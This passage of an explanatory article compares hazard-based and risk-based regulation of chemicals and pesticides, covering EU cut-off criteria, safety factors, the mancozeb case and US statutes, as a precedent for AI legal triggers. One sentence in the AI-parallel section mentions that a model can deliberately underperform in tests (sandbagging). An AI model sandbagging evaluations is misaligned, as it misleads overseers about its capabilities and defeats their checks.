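# Hazard-based and risk-based regulation of chemicals and pesticides as a precedent for AI triggers

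## Hazard, exposure, risk and legal triggers

Hazard-based and risk-based regulation are two ways of deciding when to regulate a dangerous substance. Under a hazard-based rule, a dangerous property of the substance itself, such as the capacity to cause cancer, is enough to trigger a restriction or ban. Under a risk-based rule, officials also estimate how much of the substance people or wildlife will encounter, and they act only if the expected harm is too great. Europeans have argued over the choice since their governments began setting up environmental and safety agencies in the early 1970s. The European Union now bans certain pesticides because of their hazards, while US statutes tend to be risk-based. Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence face a related choice. They can base legal duties on the computing power used to train a model, on what the model can do, or on the harm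 it is likely to cause.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a substance's inherent capacity to cause harm. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people or the environment, by what route and for how long. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given both. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), the international scheme for describing chemical dangers, gives the formula hazard × exposure = risk. The multiplication is loose, since hazard has no single unit, but it correctly implies that risk is close to zero if either factor is. A regulator can therefore lower a risk by replacing the substance or by keeping people away from it.

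Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) uses a zoo to illustrate the difference between hazard and risk in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. A tiger can inflict serious injuries wherever it is, but visitors outside its enclosure run little risk. Similarly, linseed and bitter apricot kernels release hydrogen cyanide when chewed, but in amounts too small to harm a person who follows the consumption advice. Stockholm University's *Risk before hazard* (2018) gives the example of low-energy light bulbs that contain mercury, which are harmless to handle unless someone crushes one and breathes the fumes.

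A mild substance can pose a greater risk than a potent one if people take in enough of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person can safely take in 0.001 milligrams of substance A per kilogram of body weight each day, and 1 milligram of substance B. A is a thousand times more potent. If people take in 0.00001 milligrams of A and 2 milligrams of B per kilogram each day, they are at a hundredth of the safe level for A and twice the safe level for B. A government that banned only A, because of its potency, would be addressing the smaller risk.

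People use "hazard" and "risk" almost interchangeably in everyday speech, and even regulators mix them up. *The Risk Versus Hazard Debate* (Chakraborty, 2012) reports on an Oxford panel at which Dave Bench, then chief scientist of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, admitted this. Bench thought the confusion leads people to believe that removing a hazard is the only way to reduce a risk. He preferred risk-based rules, so his remark was not neutral. He was right that there are other ways, though someone who distrusts exposure controls could reply that removing the hazard is still the most dependable one.

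### How assessors set a safe level

The BfR divides risk assessment into four steps. Assessors first identify what harm a substance can do. They then characterise that harm, including the doses at which it appears, and estimate how much of the substance people take in. Finally, they combine these findings to judge how likely the harm is. A regulator needs all four steps to apply a risk trigger, but only the beginning of this sequence to apply a pure hazard trigger (a rule that an intrinsic property alone can set off).

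The usual measure for substances in food is the acceptable daily intake. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) defines it as the amount that a person can consume every day over a lifetime without an appreciable risk to health, normally expressed in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. To find it, toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses and look for the highest dose at which they observe no harmful effect. In *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2009), EFSA described this no-effect dose as the traditional starting point. Its weakness is that it can only be one of the doses the experimenters chose. Where the data allow, EFSA now prefers to fit a curve to all the results and read off the dose that produces a small, specified effect.

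Assessors then divide the starting dose by uncertainty factors. The usual divisor is 100, which is 10 for differences between animals and humans multiplied by 10 for differences among humans. EFSA's *Draft guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (2026) splits each of these again. The animal-to-human factor consists of 4.0 for how the body absorbs, processes and excretes a substance and 2.5 for how strongly the tissues react to it. The human factor consists of 3.16 for each. Good data on a particular chemical can replace the defaults. If the starting dose comes from studies of people, assessors divide only by the 10 for differences among humans. If it comes from a study that covered only part of the animals' lives, such as the standard 90-day test, they normally divide by a further 2.

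The European Union's pesticide regulation, *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), requires the margin to be at least 100 and requires assessors to consider a larger one for especially serious effects, such as damage to the developing nervous system. The number 100 is a convention, and in the 2026 draft EFSA's Scientific Committee recommended that an international expert group evaluate its scientific basis.

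An illustrative calculation shows how the pieces fit. Suppose that the highest dose without effect in animals is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day:

10 mg/kg per day ÷ 100 = 0.1 mg/kg per day

For a person weighing 60 kilograms, the acceptable daily intake is 6 milligrams. If that person takes in 0.6 milligrams a day, the intake is a tenth of the limit and a thousandth of the dose that left the animals unharmed. Because the limit scales with body weight, the same 0.6 milligrams would be half the limit for a 12-kilogram toddler and a fifth above it for a 5-kilogram infant. The limit also depends on the evidence. If the animal study had lasted only 90 days, the extra factor of 2 would halve the limits, so the same intake would be a fifth of the adult's limit and equal to the toddler's.

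Now suppose assessors have the long study, and no child or adult takes in more than a tenth of the limit. A risk trigger would allow the substance. But suppose the animal studies also gave clear evidence of malformed offspring at doses well above 10 milligrams, so the authorities place the substance in category 1B for reproductive toxicity, which covers presumed human toxicants. A hazard trigger based on that category would bar the substance. The two triggers give different results from the same studies because only the risk trigger takes intake into account.

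The acceptable daily intake does not work for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, because toxicologists generally assume that no dose of them is entirely free of risk. EFSA's *Draft guidance on Default assumptions* points assessors to a "margin of exposure" for them instead. Assessors divide a dose that produces a small measured effect, usually extra tumours in animals, by the amount people take in. A large quotient means low concern but does not establish a safe level, so risk assessment is least able to set a firm limit for some of the substances people fear most.

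### Hazard classification

A hazard trigger needs an agreed list of hazards. Before the UN scheme, countries could disagree on whether a chemical was flammable or caused cancer, and exporters had to prepare different labels for each market. Governments called for a common system at the 1992 UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. The UN published the first version in 2003 and revises it about every two years. The eleventh revised edition appeared in September 2025, according to CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*.

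The United Nations scheme covers physical dangers such as explosiveness, dangers to health, and dangers to the environment. It sets criteria for classifying each type of danger and links the classifications to standard pictograms and warnings. It relies on existing data and does not require anyone to run new tests. It also excludes risk assessment and decisions about exposure limits, so classifying a chemical does not by itself prohibit anything.

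The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as the CLP Regulation (for classification, labelling and packaging), puts the scheme into EU law. It divides dangers into hazard classes, such as carcinogenicity, and each class into categories. Companies classify many of their own substances, but the authorities normally classify those that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, as well as the active substances of pesticides, meaning the ingredients that act on the pest. *Establishing mandatory classification of substances*, a chapter of the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU, sets out this rule.

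Regulators call the first group CMR substances, meaning those that are carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction. *Carcinogens, Germ Cell Mutagens, Reproductive Toxicants* (2025), from France's national research centre (CNRS), restates the EU criteria. The criteria for carcinogens are as follows.

| Category | Status | Usual evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Known human carcinogen | Studies of people that establish causation | "Danger"; may cause cancer |
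| 1B | Presumed human carcinogen | Sufficient evidence from animal experiments | "Danger"; may cause cancer |
| 2 | Suspected human carcinogen | Human or animal evidence too weak for category 1 | "Warning"; suspected of causing cancer |

The categories for mutagens and reproductive toxicants, like those for carcinogens, rank the strength of the evidence, whereas in many other hazard classes a higher category means a more severe danger. A weak carcinogen with excellent human studies therefore belongs in category 1A, while a potent one with poor studies may be in category 2. In *Regulatory aspects of developmental toxicology and endocrine effects*, a talk from the BfR's pesticide safety department, Solecki (2018) regretted that regulators had no agreed way to grade substances that harm the unborn child by potency. Solecki thought assessors should identify a hazard and then judge its degree.

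Dose still has some influence on classification. Experts would not normally classify a substance for reproductive effects that appear only at doses high enough to leave the test animals prostrate or kill many of them. They also do not classify it if they can show conclusively that the mechanism is irrelevant to humans. Both exceptions require expert judgement, and for carcinogens the criteria lean towards caution, since lowering the level of concern generally takes more complete information than raising it. So although a hazard trigger is described as testing an "intrinsic property" of a substance, whether that property is legally recognised depends on how a panel weighs the studies.

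### The four parts of a trigger rule

A trigger is a legal condition that, once met, brings a duty, restriction or ban into force. Every trigger rule has four parts: the property tested, who must prove it, what happens when the condition is met, and what exceptions exist. Arguments about hazard and risk tend to focus on the property tested, but the other three parts can matter as much to a manufacturer or someone living beside a sprayed field.

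The property may be a hazard category, as with the presumed reproductive toxicant above, or how intake compares with a safe level. Some rules use both. Chakraborty described the EU pesticide rules that took effect in 2011 as containing "hazard triggers", tests that a substance has to pass before its risk is assessed.

The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing. For pesticides, the European Union requires the applicant to submit a dossier, in principle complete, before it will approve an active substance. One member state evaluates the dossier, EFSA reviews the science, and the European Commission takes the final decision. Missing evidence counts against the applicant. Where the law instead requires the authority to prove danger before restricting a product, the product stays on sale if that evidence is missing. A risk trigger that puts the burden on the company can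 therefore be stricter in practice than a hazard trigger that puts it on the state.

The legal effects of a hazard classification range from a label to a ban. The US workplace rule in eCFR's *Hazard communication* starts from hazard classification, much like the EU's pesticide law, and its criteria largely follow the UN scheme. It requires that employers and their workers receive the hazard information through labels and other means. Few people object to a hazard trigger of that kind. The dispute is over hazard triggers that remove products from the market, because ignoring exposure has much more serious consequences there.

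The 2009 pesticide law makes an exception to its hazard-based rule when human exposure is negligible, so regulators can still approve some reproductive toxicants in category 1B. The substance must be used in closed systems or other conditions that exclude contact with people, and its residues in food must not exceed a default value, which Solecki gives as 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. The substance in the worked example would not qualify. A person would have to eat 60 kilograms of food a day with residues at the default value to take in 0.6 milligrams, so the actual residues must be well above that value, even though the intake is a tenth of the acceptable level. But the negligible-exposure test is not always stricter than a safety test. Solecki pointed out that for substances with a very low safe level, residues at the default value could still amount to a relevant exposure.

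### A possible parallel with AI

The same vocabulary may fit AI models. A model's capability, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, would correspond to hazard, while access to the model, its safeguards and the presence of capable attackers would correspond to exposure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, come close to this division without drawing it from chemicals law. They treat capability as a key risk factor alongside the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors and society's preparedness, and consider capability easier to evaluate than risk. One difficulty with the analogy is that a model, unlike a pesticide, can deliberately underperform in tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes this behaviour, called sandbagging, among the model propensities it counts as sources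 of risk.

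## The case for banning by hazard, and the EU pesticide cut-offs

Supporters of hazard-based bans would refuse to approve the reproductive toxicant in the earlier worked example, even though nobody took in more than a tenth of the acceptable amount. They doubt that regulators can know how much of a pesticide people will take in, or keep the amount that low for as long as the product is on sale. The most active supporters are environmental groups, including the Pesticide Action Network (PAN) and ChemSec, a Swedish non-profit. In January 2019, after a special committee had examined how the EU approves pesticides, the European Parliament also called for "full and uniform application" of the hazard-based bans in EU law, by 526 votes to 66 with 72 abstentions (*Union's authorisation procedure for pesticides*).

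### Removing the hazard

Much of the argument comes from industrial safety. PAN UK's *Hazard vs. Risk-Based Approaches to Protecting Health and Environment from Pesticides* (2021) applies the hierarchy of control, which ranks ways to control a risk. The best is to eliminate the hazard, for instance by growing a pest-resistant crop that needs no spraying. The next best is to switch to a less toxic product, followed by physical measures such as no-spray zones, then training and instructions, and finally protective equipment such as gloves and masks. Measures near the bottom depend on people behaving correctly every day, and PAN UK considers them especially unreliable. Its director, Keith Tyrell, used to work on accident prevention at oil, gas and chemical plants, and was shocked to find that protective equipment was often the only safeguard against pesticides.

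*Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance thiacloprid* (Abdourahime, Anastassiadou and colleagues, 2019), an EFSA review of an insecticide, contains a small example of such a failure. It uses data from three plants where workers treat seeds with the insecticide. In one plant, a worker who had cleaned the treatment chamber with compressed air had an estimated exposure above the short-term limit. Exposure was much lower in the other two plants, where nobody did this. Three plants are too few to show how common the problem is, and someone who prefers risk-based rules could reply that the regulator should forbid compressed air. But the regulator would have to think of that in advance, and then make sure that every plant complied.

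PAN UK also cites reports of 10,000 to 20,000 acute pesticide poisonings a year in the United States, and Tyrell mentions a study that found pesticides poison more than 40% of farmers and farmworkers every year. These figures support the general point that safeguards fail, but they are weaker evidence for the EU's particular bans, which do not cover acute toxicity. If a pesticide can poison a careless user within hours but has none of the properties on the EU's list, it goes on to an ordinary risk assessment.

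### Unknown exposure and uncertain safe levels

ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* questions whether regulators can estimate exposure at all. Workers may be exposed to a chemical in the factory, consumers may be exposed for years at home, and others may be exposed through waste or recycled goods. Often the authorities do not know which products contain it. This argument is stronger for industrial chemicals than for pesticides, since a pesticide company has to describe the crops and conditions of use in its application. ChemSec also says that current legislation ignores the combined effect of many chemicals. That is not quite right for pesticides, because the 2009 regulation requires assessors to consider known combined effects wherever EFSA has accepted a method for doing so.

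PAN UK quotes Bjorn Hansen, then head of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), as saying that officials can stop at the hazard classification if exposure is certain, because a risk is then likely. For this reason many supporters prefer the term "generic risk approach", which means restricting a class of hazardous substances across whole groups of uses and presuming exposure instead of measuring it. The presumption is reasonable for pesticides, which farmers release into the environment on purpose, but even certain exposure can be far too small to matter.

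Even a good estimate of exposure is of little use if the safe level is wrong. ChemSec gives the example of bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics. In 2006 EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It cut this by a factor of 10 in 2015, after 800 more studies, and by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023. On those figures, a person who took in 1% of the 2006 limit would be taking in about 2,000 times the current limit. ChemSec thinks regulators should have banned BPA decades ago, since by the 1990s scientists had found evidence of harm to the foetus at low doses and shown that BPA could leach out of bottles. The case shows that an official safe level can be badly wrong. It is less clear that a hazard trigger would have worked sooner, because the authorities would still have had to accept the early evidence and classify BPA as hazardous.

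Some substances may have no safe level. ChemSec says this of carcinogens and endocrine disruptors (substances that cause harm by altering the hormone system). Toxicologists generally accept the claim for carcinogens that damage DNA, but not for every carcinogen, and EU pesticide law treats category 1B carcinogens "without a threshold" separately from the rest. Scientists disagree about endocrine disruptors. The claim is harder to sustain for reproductive toxicants, since assessors do set limits for them. Thiacloprid, the insecticide in the seed plants, is a presumed reproductive toxicant, and assessors had calculated the limit that the worker with the compressed air exceeded.

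### Cost and early warning

A hazard trigger should also be cheap to apply. De Sadeleer (2021), in *Glyphosate as an active substance authorized under EU pesticide regulations*, considers it faster and less expensive than a full risk assessment. PAN UK expects further savings because nobody has to train farmers to handle a banned substance or inspect farms to check that they handle it properly. It acknowledges that nobody has estimated how much the EU's hazard-based bans have saved. The mancozeb case below also involved years of work.

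ChemSec also thinks clear bans help companies plan. If a manufacturer knows that regulators will ban a whole class of substances, it can start looking for replacements before anyone has calculated the risk of each use, and firms that make safer products can expect customers. This only helps if companies can predict how the authorities will classify a substance, which is easier for some properties than others.

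ChemSec also claims that there is "not one single example" of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical. That would be difficult to prove. The harm from a dangerous chemical left on the market may eventually appear in patients or rivers, but banning a safe chemical produces nothing comparable to observe.

### What EU law bars

The EU approves active substances, and member states then authorise the products that contain them. Annex II of the EU's pesticide regulation lists the cut-off criteria, which are hazard properties that bar an active substance from approval. Some of these criteria have exceptions, one for when exposure is negligible and another, in Article 4(7), for when farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to plants.

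| Property | Exception for negligible exposure | Exception under Article 4(7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagen, category 1A or 1B | No | No |
| Carcinogen, category 1A or 1B | Yes | Only for 1B with a threshold |
| Toxic for reproduction, category 1A or 1B | Yes | Only for 1B |
| Endocrine disruptor in humans | Yes | Yes |
| Endocrine disruptor in wildlife | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent pollutant (three types) | No | No |

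A category 2 classification, for suspected hazards, does not bar approval. The list also leaves out many other ways a pesticide can do harm, so PAN UK describes the EU system as only partly hazard-based. It points out that pesticides exist to kill living things, and that banning them for any hazard would leave few, if any, synthetic pesticides on the market. Lawmakers therefore had to decide which hazards were bad enough to justify a ban, which involves a judgement about risk.

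Under Article 4 of the European Union's pesticide regulation, assessors first check whether a substance is a mutagen, carcinogen, reproductive toxicant or persistent pollutant, as defined in Annex II. If it is, their draft report covers only those points. Otherwise, they assess the remaining criteria, including the ordinary risks to people, wildlife and groundwater. They test for endocrine disruption at this later stage, so failing that test does not limit the report in the same way.

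A substance counts as an endocrine disruptor if it has an adverse effect on a living organism or its offspring, it alters the function of the hormone system, and the adverse effect is a consequence of that alteration. Harm to the hormone system that follows from some other kind of poisoning does not count. The regulation required the Commission to propose criteria by December 2013, but after a long dispute the present criteria took effect only in November 2018.

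Substances approved under the previous law kept their approval when the 2009 regulation came into force, and they normally faced the cut-offs only when that approval came up for renewal. PAN UK overlooked this when it inferred that none of the 467 pesticides on the EU's approved list in 2021 had a cut-off property. Thiacloprid was already classified in category 1B for reproductive toxicity while its renewal was pending.

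### The tests for persistent pollutants

The cut-offs for persistent pollutants are unusual in having numerical limits. A substance's half-life is the time half of it takes to break down. If the half-life in soil is 120 days, about 12% of the substance remains after a year. The bioconcentration factor compares the concentration in fish or other aquatic life with that in the surrounding water. At a factor of 2,000, fish in water containing 0.001 milligrams of a substance per litre would build up about 2 milligrams per kilogram.

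Annex II bars persistent organic pollutants (POPs), substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), and substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB).

| Test | POP | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 2 months | Over 60 days in the sea, or 40 days in fresh or estuarine water | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 6 months | Over 180 days in the sea, or 120 days in fresh or estuarine water | Over 180 days |
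| Half-life in soil | Over 6 months | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 5,000 | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Further test | Can travel far from its source | Toxic | None |

A substance counts as persistent if it exceeds any one of the half-lives in its column, but it must also meet the tests in the last two rows. The POP criteria allow some alternatives. If nobody has measured bioconcentration, assessors can use how the substance divides between water and octanol, an oily solvent. The limit is a concentration 100,000 times higher in octanol than in water (a logarithm of 5). High toxicity can also replace the bioaccumulation figure. For long-distance travel, assessors may rely on measurements in remote places or on models, and a substance that moves mainly through the air must have a half-life in air of more than two days.

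A substance is toxic under the PBT test if its no-effect level for aquatic life under long-term exposure is below 0.01 milligrams per litre. It also qualifies if it is a category 1A or 1B carcinogen or mutagen, is a reproductive toxicant in any category, or damages organs after repeated exposure. So a suspected reproductive toxicant, which would otherwise pass the cut-offs, can fail if it also persists and accumulates.

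The vPvB test does not require any evidence of toxicity. It is meant to stop a substance from building up in the environment before anyone knows its effects there, because by the time they are known it would be too late to remove it. The test has more to do with future exposure than with hazard, since persistence and bioaccumulation are among the best predictors of exposure. The usual complaint that hazard-based rules ignore exposure is therefore least convincing for this test.

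The numerical limits make the outcome predictable, but they also mean that a small difference in one measurement can decide whether a pesticide is barred outright. Suppose a toxic pesticide has a half-life of 150 days in soil. If its bioconcentration factor is 2,100, it is barred however little of it farmers use, but if the factor is 1,900, it passes and assessors estimate its risks in the ordinary way.

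### The two exceptions

The negligible-exposure test described earlier, which requires no contact with people and minimal residues in food, applies to carcinogens and substances that disrupt human hormones as well as reproductive toxicants. For substances that disrupt hormones in wildlife, Annex II requires negligible exposure of the organisms concerned but does not define "negligible".

When a company relies on this exception, regulators have to assess exposure as part of a hazard-based decision. Bayer relied on it when it applied to renew thiacloprid's approval, and EFSA's staff had to work from the Commission's draft guidance because there was no final version. Abdourahime and colleagues took protective equipment into account when they estimated workers' exposure. They found that residues of thiacloprid itself would stay below 0.01 milligrams per kilogram in food, but thought that residues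 of its breakdown products might not.

Under Article 4(7), the applicant must provide documented evidence that the substance is necessary to control a serious danger to plant health, such as a pest or disease, that other available means, including non-chemical methods, cannot adequately control. The European Union can then approve the substance for up to five years, on condition that users minimise the exposure of people and the environment. Each member state may authorise products only if it faces the danger on its own territory, and it must draw up a plan to phase them out. The approval can be renewed for up to five years at a time, and the regulation sets no final date.

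This exception never covers mutagens, persistent pollutants, known human carcinogens, category 1B carcinogens without a threshold, or known human reproductive toxicants. As worded, it also lifts only the hazard-based bars, so it does not help a substance that fails the ordinary assessment, for instance because it contaminates groundwater. Bayer asked for this exception too, arguing that thiacloprid was essential in 26 European countries.

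Under a separate rule, Article 53, a member state can authorise a product in an emergency for up to 120 days. PAN UK gives 120 days as the limit for exceptions to the cut-offs in general, but Article 4(7) allows longer ones. The rules may soon change. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reported that EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amendments in September 2026. PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) objects that the amendments would broaden the exceptions.

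### Candidates for substitution

Some substances pass the cut-offs, or are exempt from them because exposure is negligible, but still cause concern. The EU approves these as candidates for substitution for at most seven years at a time, compared with ten for an ordinary first approval and fifteen for an ordinary renewal.

A substance becomes a candidate if its safe level is significantly lower than that of most others in its group, or if it meets two of the three PBT tests. The toxic pesticide with a bioconcentration factor of 1,900 would therefore qualify. A substance can also qualify if it has effects, such as damage to the developing nervous system, that remain worrying even with very large buffer zones or extensive protective equipment. Another ground is that much of the substance consists of inactive isomers, variants of the molecule that add to the chemical load without helping to control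 the pest.

Member states then carry out a comparative assessment of products that contain a candidate. They can refuse a product if another product or a non-chemical method would serve the same purpose with significantly less risk. For environmental risks, the difference normally counts as significant if the ratio of the toxic dose to the expected exposure is at least ten times higher for the alternative. If the product's ratio is 5, for example, the alternative's would normally have to be at least 50.

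De Sadeleer describes the underlying principle as allowing a ban merely because a substance that appears less dangerous is available. Annex IV of the European Union's regulation sets much stricter conditions. The alternative must have a similar effect on the pest and no significant economic or practical disadvantages for the farmer. Enough different chemicals must also remain on the market to keep pests from becoming resistant. A hazard property can put a substance on the list of candidates for replacement, but regulators decide whether to replace a product by comparing risks.

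### Mancozeb, from classification to refusal

The history of mancozeb shows how these rules work together. Farmers used this fungicide on potatoes, vines, fruit trees, carrots and onions. The EU approved it for ten years from July 2006, and the Commission later extended the approval to January 2021 while the renewal was under way. *UPL Europe and Indofil Industries (Netherlands) v Commission* (2025), the General Court's judgment in a case brought by two manufacturers, describes what happened.

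The United Kingdom, then still a member state, led the evaluation. In August 2017 it also sent a proposal on mancozeb's classification to ECHA, whose experts advise on classification. Mancozeb was then in category 2 for reproductive toxicity, and the UK proposed removing that classification. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee disagreed, concluding in November 2018 that mancozeb belonged in category 1B, which would make it subject to a cut-off. The manufacturers objected that the experts had given too much weight to a breakdown product, ethylene thiourea, instead of judging mancozeb itself.

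In June 2019 EFSA concluded that mancozeb was not expected to meet the approval criteria. Greece took over the evaluation after Brexit and submitted a revised report in September 2020. Greece had found a use that would be safe for farm workers and people living nearby, provided that farmers changed their practices on cereals and the product came in water-soluble bags. But it still considered mancozeb an endocrine disruptor and a risk to birds, mammals and insects, and advised against approval. The manufacturers argued that the safe use entitled them to seek the exception under Article 4(7).

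The Commission refused to renew mancozeb's approval on 14 December 2020. It cited the category 1B classification and said that mancozeb met the criteria for an endocrine disruptor, and that people's exposure other than through food exceeded the limits when it was used on tomatoes, potatoes, cereals and grapevines. Exposure was therefore not negligible, and the Commission also ruled out Article 4(7).

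Yet the Commission did not formally classify mancozeb in category 1B until March 2021, three months after it made this decision. In 2024 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that the committee's opinion was not binding and could not justify the refusal by itself. The following year the General Court found that EFSA had relied only on that opinion for this ground. The court said it did not matter that the new classification was almost ready. Although the rule is supposed to depend on an intrinsic property, its application here depended heavily on the date of a legal document.

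Estimates of exposure also counted against mancozeb, so it is not a pure example of a hazard-based ban. Even with the cut-off, more than two years passed between the committee's conclusion and the refusal, while assessors continued to study exposure and possible safe uses.

### The loss of safe uses

The main objection to hazard-based bans is that they remove safe uses along with dangerous ones. PAN UK accepts that the bans leave farmers with fewer pesticides. It sees the question as how much risk a society will tolerate, and thinks some substances are too dangerous for society to rely on safeguards. This is a reason to accept losing some safe uses, but it does not show that the loss is small.

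Supporters can also point to the exception for negligible exposure, but the substance in the worked example does not qualify because exposure to it is more than negligible.

A better reply is that a "safe use" is a prediction about how people will behave. Greece's safe use of mancozeb required farmers to change their practices, and one cleaning method can change the result at the seed plants. But some of these predictions are more reliable than others, and a ban treats them all as equally unreliable. Water-soluble bags protect even a careless person mixing the product, while a rule about wearing gloves protects only those who follow it.

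PAN UK also argues that a ban cuts the chance of exposure to zero. An effective ban does this for the banned substance, but the farmer still has a pest to deal with. If the farmer switches to another chemical, the result is substitution, the second-best option in the hierarchy of control, and the ban's benefit depends on how dangerous the replacement is.

The case for a ban is therefore strongest for mutagens, where there may be no safe dose, and for persistent pollutants, which nobody can retrieve once they have spread. It is weakest for a reproductive toxicant that has a well-established threshold and is used in ways that reliably keep exposure far below it. Banning such a chemical protects against a mistaken safe level or a failed safeguard. Whether that protection justifies the ban depends on how likely those failures are, which a hazard classification does not measure.

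## The case for regulating by assessed risk, and the US statutes

Supporters of risk-based regulation want officials to judge each use of a chemical separately and restrict only the uses where the expected harm is too great. They would approve the reproductive toxicant in the earlier worked example. The chemical industry, many farm groups, and some academics and regulators take this view. *Hazard v. Risk in EU Chemicals Regulation* (Nordlander, Simon and Pearson, 2010) and *Risk versus Hazard* (Löfstedt, 2011) set out the European case. Congress has written risk-based tests into most US chemicals law. It also wrote a very strict hazard trigger for cancer-causing substances in food, part of which is still in force.

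### Dose and the loss of safe uses

The argument is that harm depends on dose. Almost anything harms people in large enough amounts, and many hazardous substances are harmless in small ones. *The Hazard of Forgetting about Risk* (2011), a comment on Löfstedt's article, gives the example of table salt. Nancy Beck, a toxicologist who had held senior posts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), used ibuprofen as an example in a 2021 column for Chemical Watch. The drug can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, but the recommended dose should not hurt someone with healthy kidneys. Regulators therefore require a warning label and leave the drug on sale.

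English courts have reasoned similarly about accidents. Chakraborty reports that Mark Tyler, a health and safety lawyer on the Oxford panel, cited *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 case about a cricket ball that flew out of a ground and hit someone in the road. The House of Lords held that the possibility of injury was not enough for liability, because life would be almost impossible if people had to guard against every foreseeable risk. The case concerned compensation for one accident, so it does not show how a government should regulate a chemical that reaches millions of people.

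If harm depends on dose, a ban that applies at any dose will remove some products that hurt nobody. Nordlander, Simon and Pearson object that EU law often restricts products based on how an ingredient is classified, regardless of the risk the product poses. They also think this discourages innovation. A company has less reason to develop a new use for a substance if a change of classification could take it off the market. ChemSec believes that bans encourage innovation. Both effects are possible, since a ban gives companies a reason to research replacements but discourages research into the substances it might cover.

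Löfstedt told the Oxford panel that hazard-based thinking could lead to bans on petrol, cars and even computers. This exaggerates the other side's position, since even PAN UK does not propose to ban every hazard. But lawmakers chose the properties on the EU's list once, for all substances and uses, and supporters of hazard triggers need to explain why officials should not make that judgement again for each use, when they know more than the lawmakers did.

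### Substitutes and selective bans

A ban can also push farmers towards a worse product. Suppose, with invented figures, that people take in a tenth of the safe amount of a fungicide in category 1B. After a ban, farmers switch to a product that has no cut-off property but is less effective, so they spray more of it, and people take in nine-tenths of its safe amount. Both products are within their limits, but the ban has reduced the margin of safety. For this reason, Dave Bench, the British regulator on the Oxford panel, wanted research into such trade-offs. The French farmers' union FNSEA makes a related demand with its slogan "no ban without a solution". The strength of the argument depends on how often replacements are worse.

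Löfstedt also complains that regulators are inconsistent. He interviewed 45 regulators, policymakers and industry representatives in eight EU countries, as well as Commission officials, about bisphenol A and the flame retardant deca-BDE. He found no agreement on when to regulate by hazard and when by risk. Britain relied more on risk than Sweden did, and agencies within the same country differed. At Oxford he accused some governments of choosing whichever approach was politically convenient. A country that does not make a chemical, for example, loses little by banning it on hazard grounds.

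Sweden's treatment of fish gives some support to this suspicion. Swedish governments have pressed for hazard-based bans on industrial chemicals. But when the EU set limits for dioxins in food in 2001, Sweden and Finland stood to lose their Baltic herring catch. They obtained an exemption that let them sell Baltic fish above the limit at home, provided they advised consumers about the risk.

This is a weaker argument for risk triggers than it first appears, because a government can also use a risk assessment selectively, for instance to defend a chemical that its own factories produce. If the problem is that countries switch between approaches, applying either one uniformly would solve it. The "full and uniform application" of the pesticide bans that the European Parliament called for would work as well as Löfstedt's proposals.

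### Trade law

The EU's hazard-based rules also affect farmers and manufacturers elsewhere. When the EU refuses to approve a pesticide, it usually lowers the amount it allows in imported food, often to the default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. A grower abroad can then lose European customers even if the residues on the crop are too small to matter. Nordlander, Simon and Pearson argue that hazard-based regulation tends to conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

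One WTO agreement covers food safety, including pesticide residues, and requires governments to base their measures on an assessment of the risks. Another covers technical rules, such as those on classification and labelling, and forbids governments from restricting trade more than necessary for a legitimate purpose.

The closest precedent is a 1998 ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body against the EU's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU had studies suggesting that the hormones could cause cancer, but the studies did not evaluate the residues in meat from treated cattle. The EU therefore had evidence of a hazard but had not assessed the risk. Parts of the ruling also help defenders of hazard triggers. The Appellate Body accepted that a risk assessment need not produce a numerical probability, that it can take account of farmers misusing a product, and that a government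 may choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide.

At a WTO committee meeting in November 2008, 22 governments, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, criticised the EU's plans to classify borates and nickel compounds as hazardous. These complaints are not legal findings, though they show that the rules cause commercial conflict. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice upheld both classifications under EU law, reasoning that classifying a substance means evaluating its intrinsic hazards, not the risks of a particular use. The trade argument is stronger against a ban than against a label, because buyers can still choose a labelled product.

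### How the United States tests pesticides

US law applies several risk triggers to chemicals. The main ones differ in what they cover and in whether officials may consider costs.

| Subject | Test | Do costs count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide use, including risks to workers and wildlife | No "unreasonable adverse effects" | Yes |
| Pesticide residues in food | "Reasonable certainty" of no harm | Only in a narrow exception |
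| Industrial chemicals | No "unreasonable risk" | Not in finding a risk, but in choosing how to reduce it |
| Food and colour additives that cause cancer | None may be approved | No |

The first test comes from the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. To sell a pesticide, a company must register it with the EPA and supply the evidence. Agency scientists estimate the risks to people and wildlife when farmers use the product as directed and in the ways common in practice. The EPA then weighs those risks against the economic, social and environmental benefits of the use. If the risks are too high, it can ask for lower doses, protective clothing or fewer crops before it refuses the product. These conditions go on the label, and a farmer who ignores them breaks the law. The EPA reviews each registration at least every 15 years.

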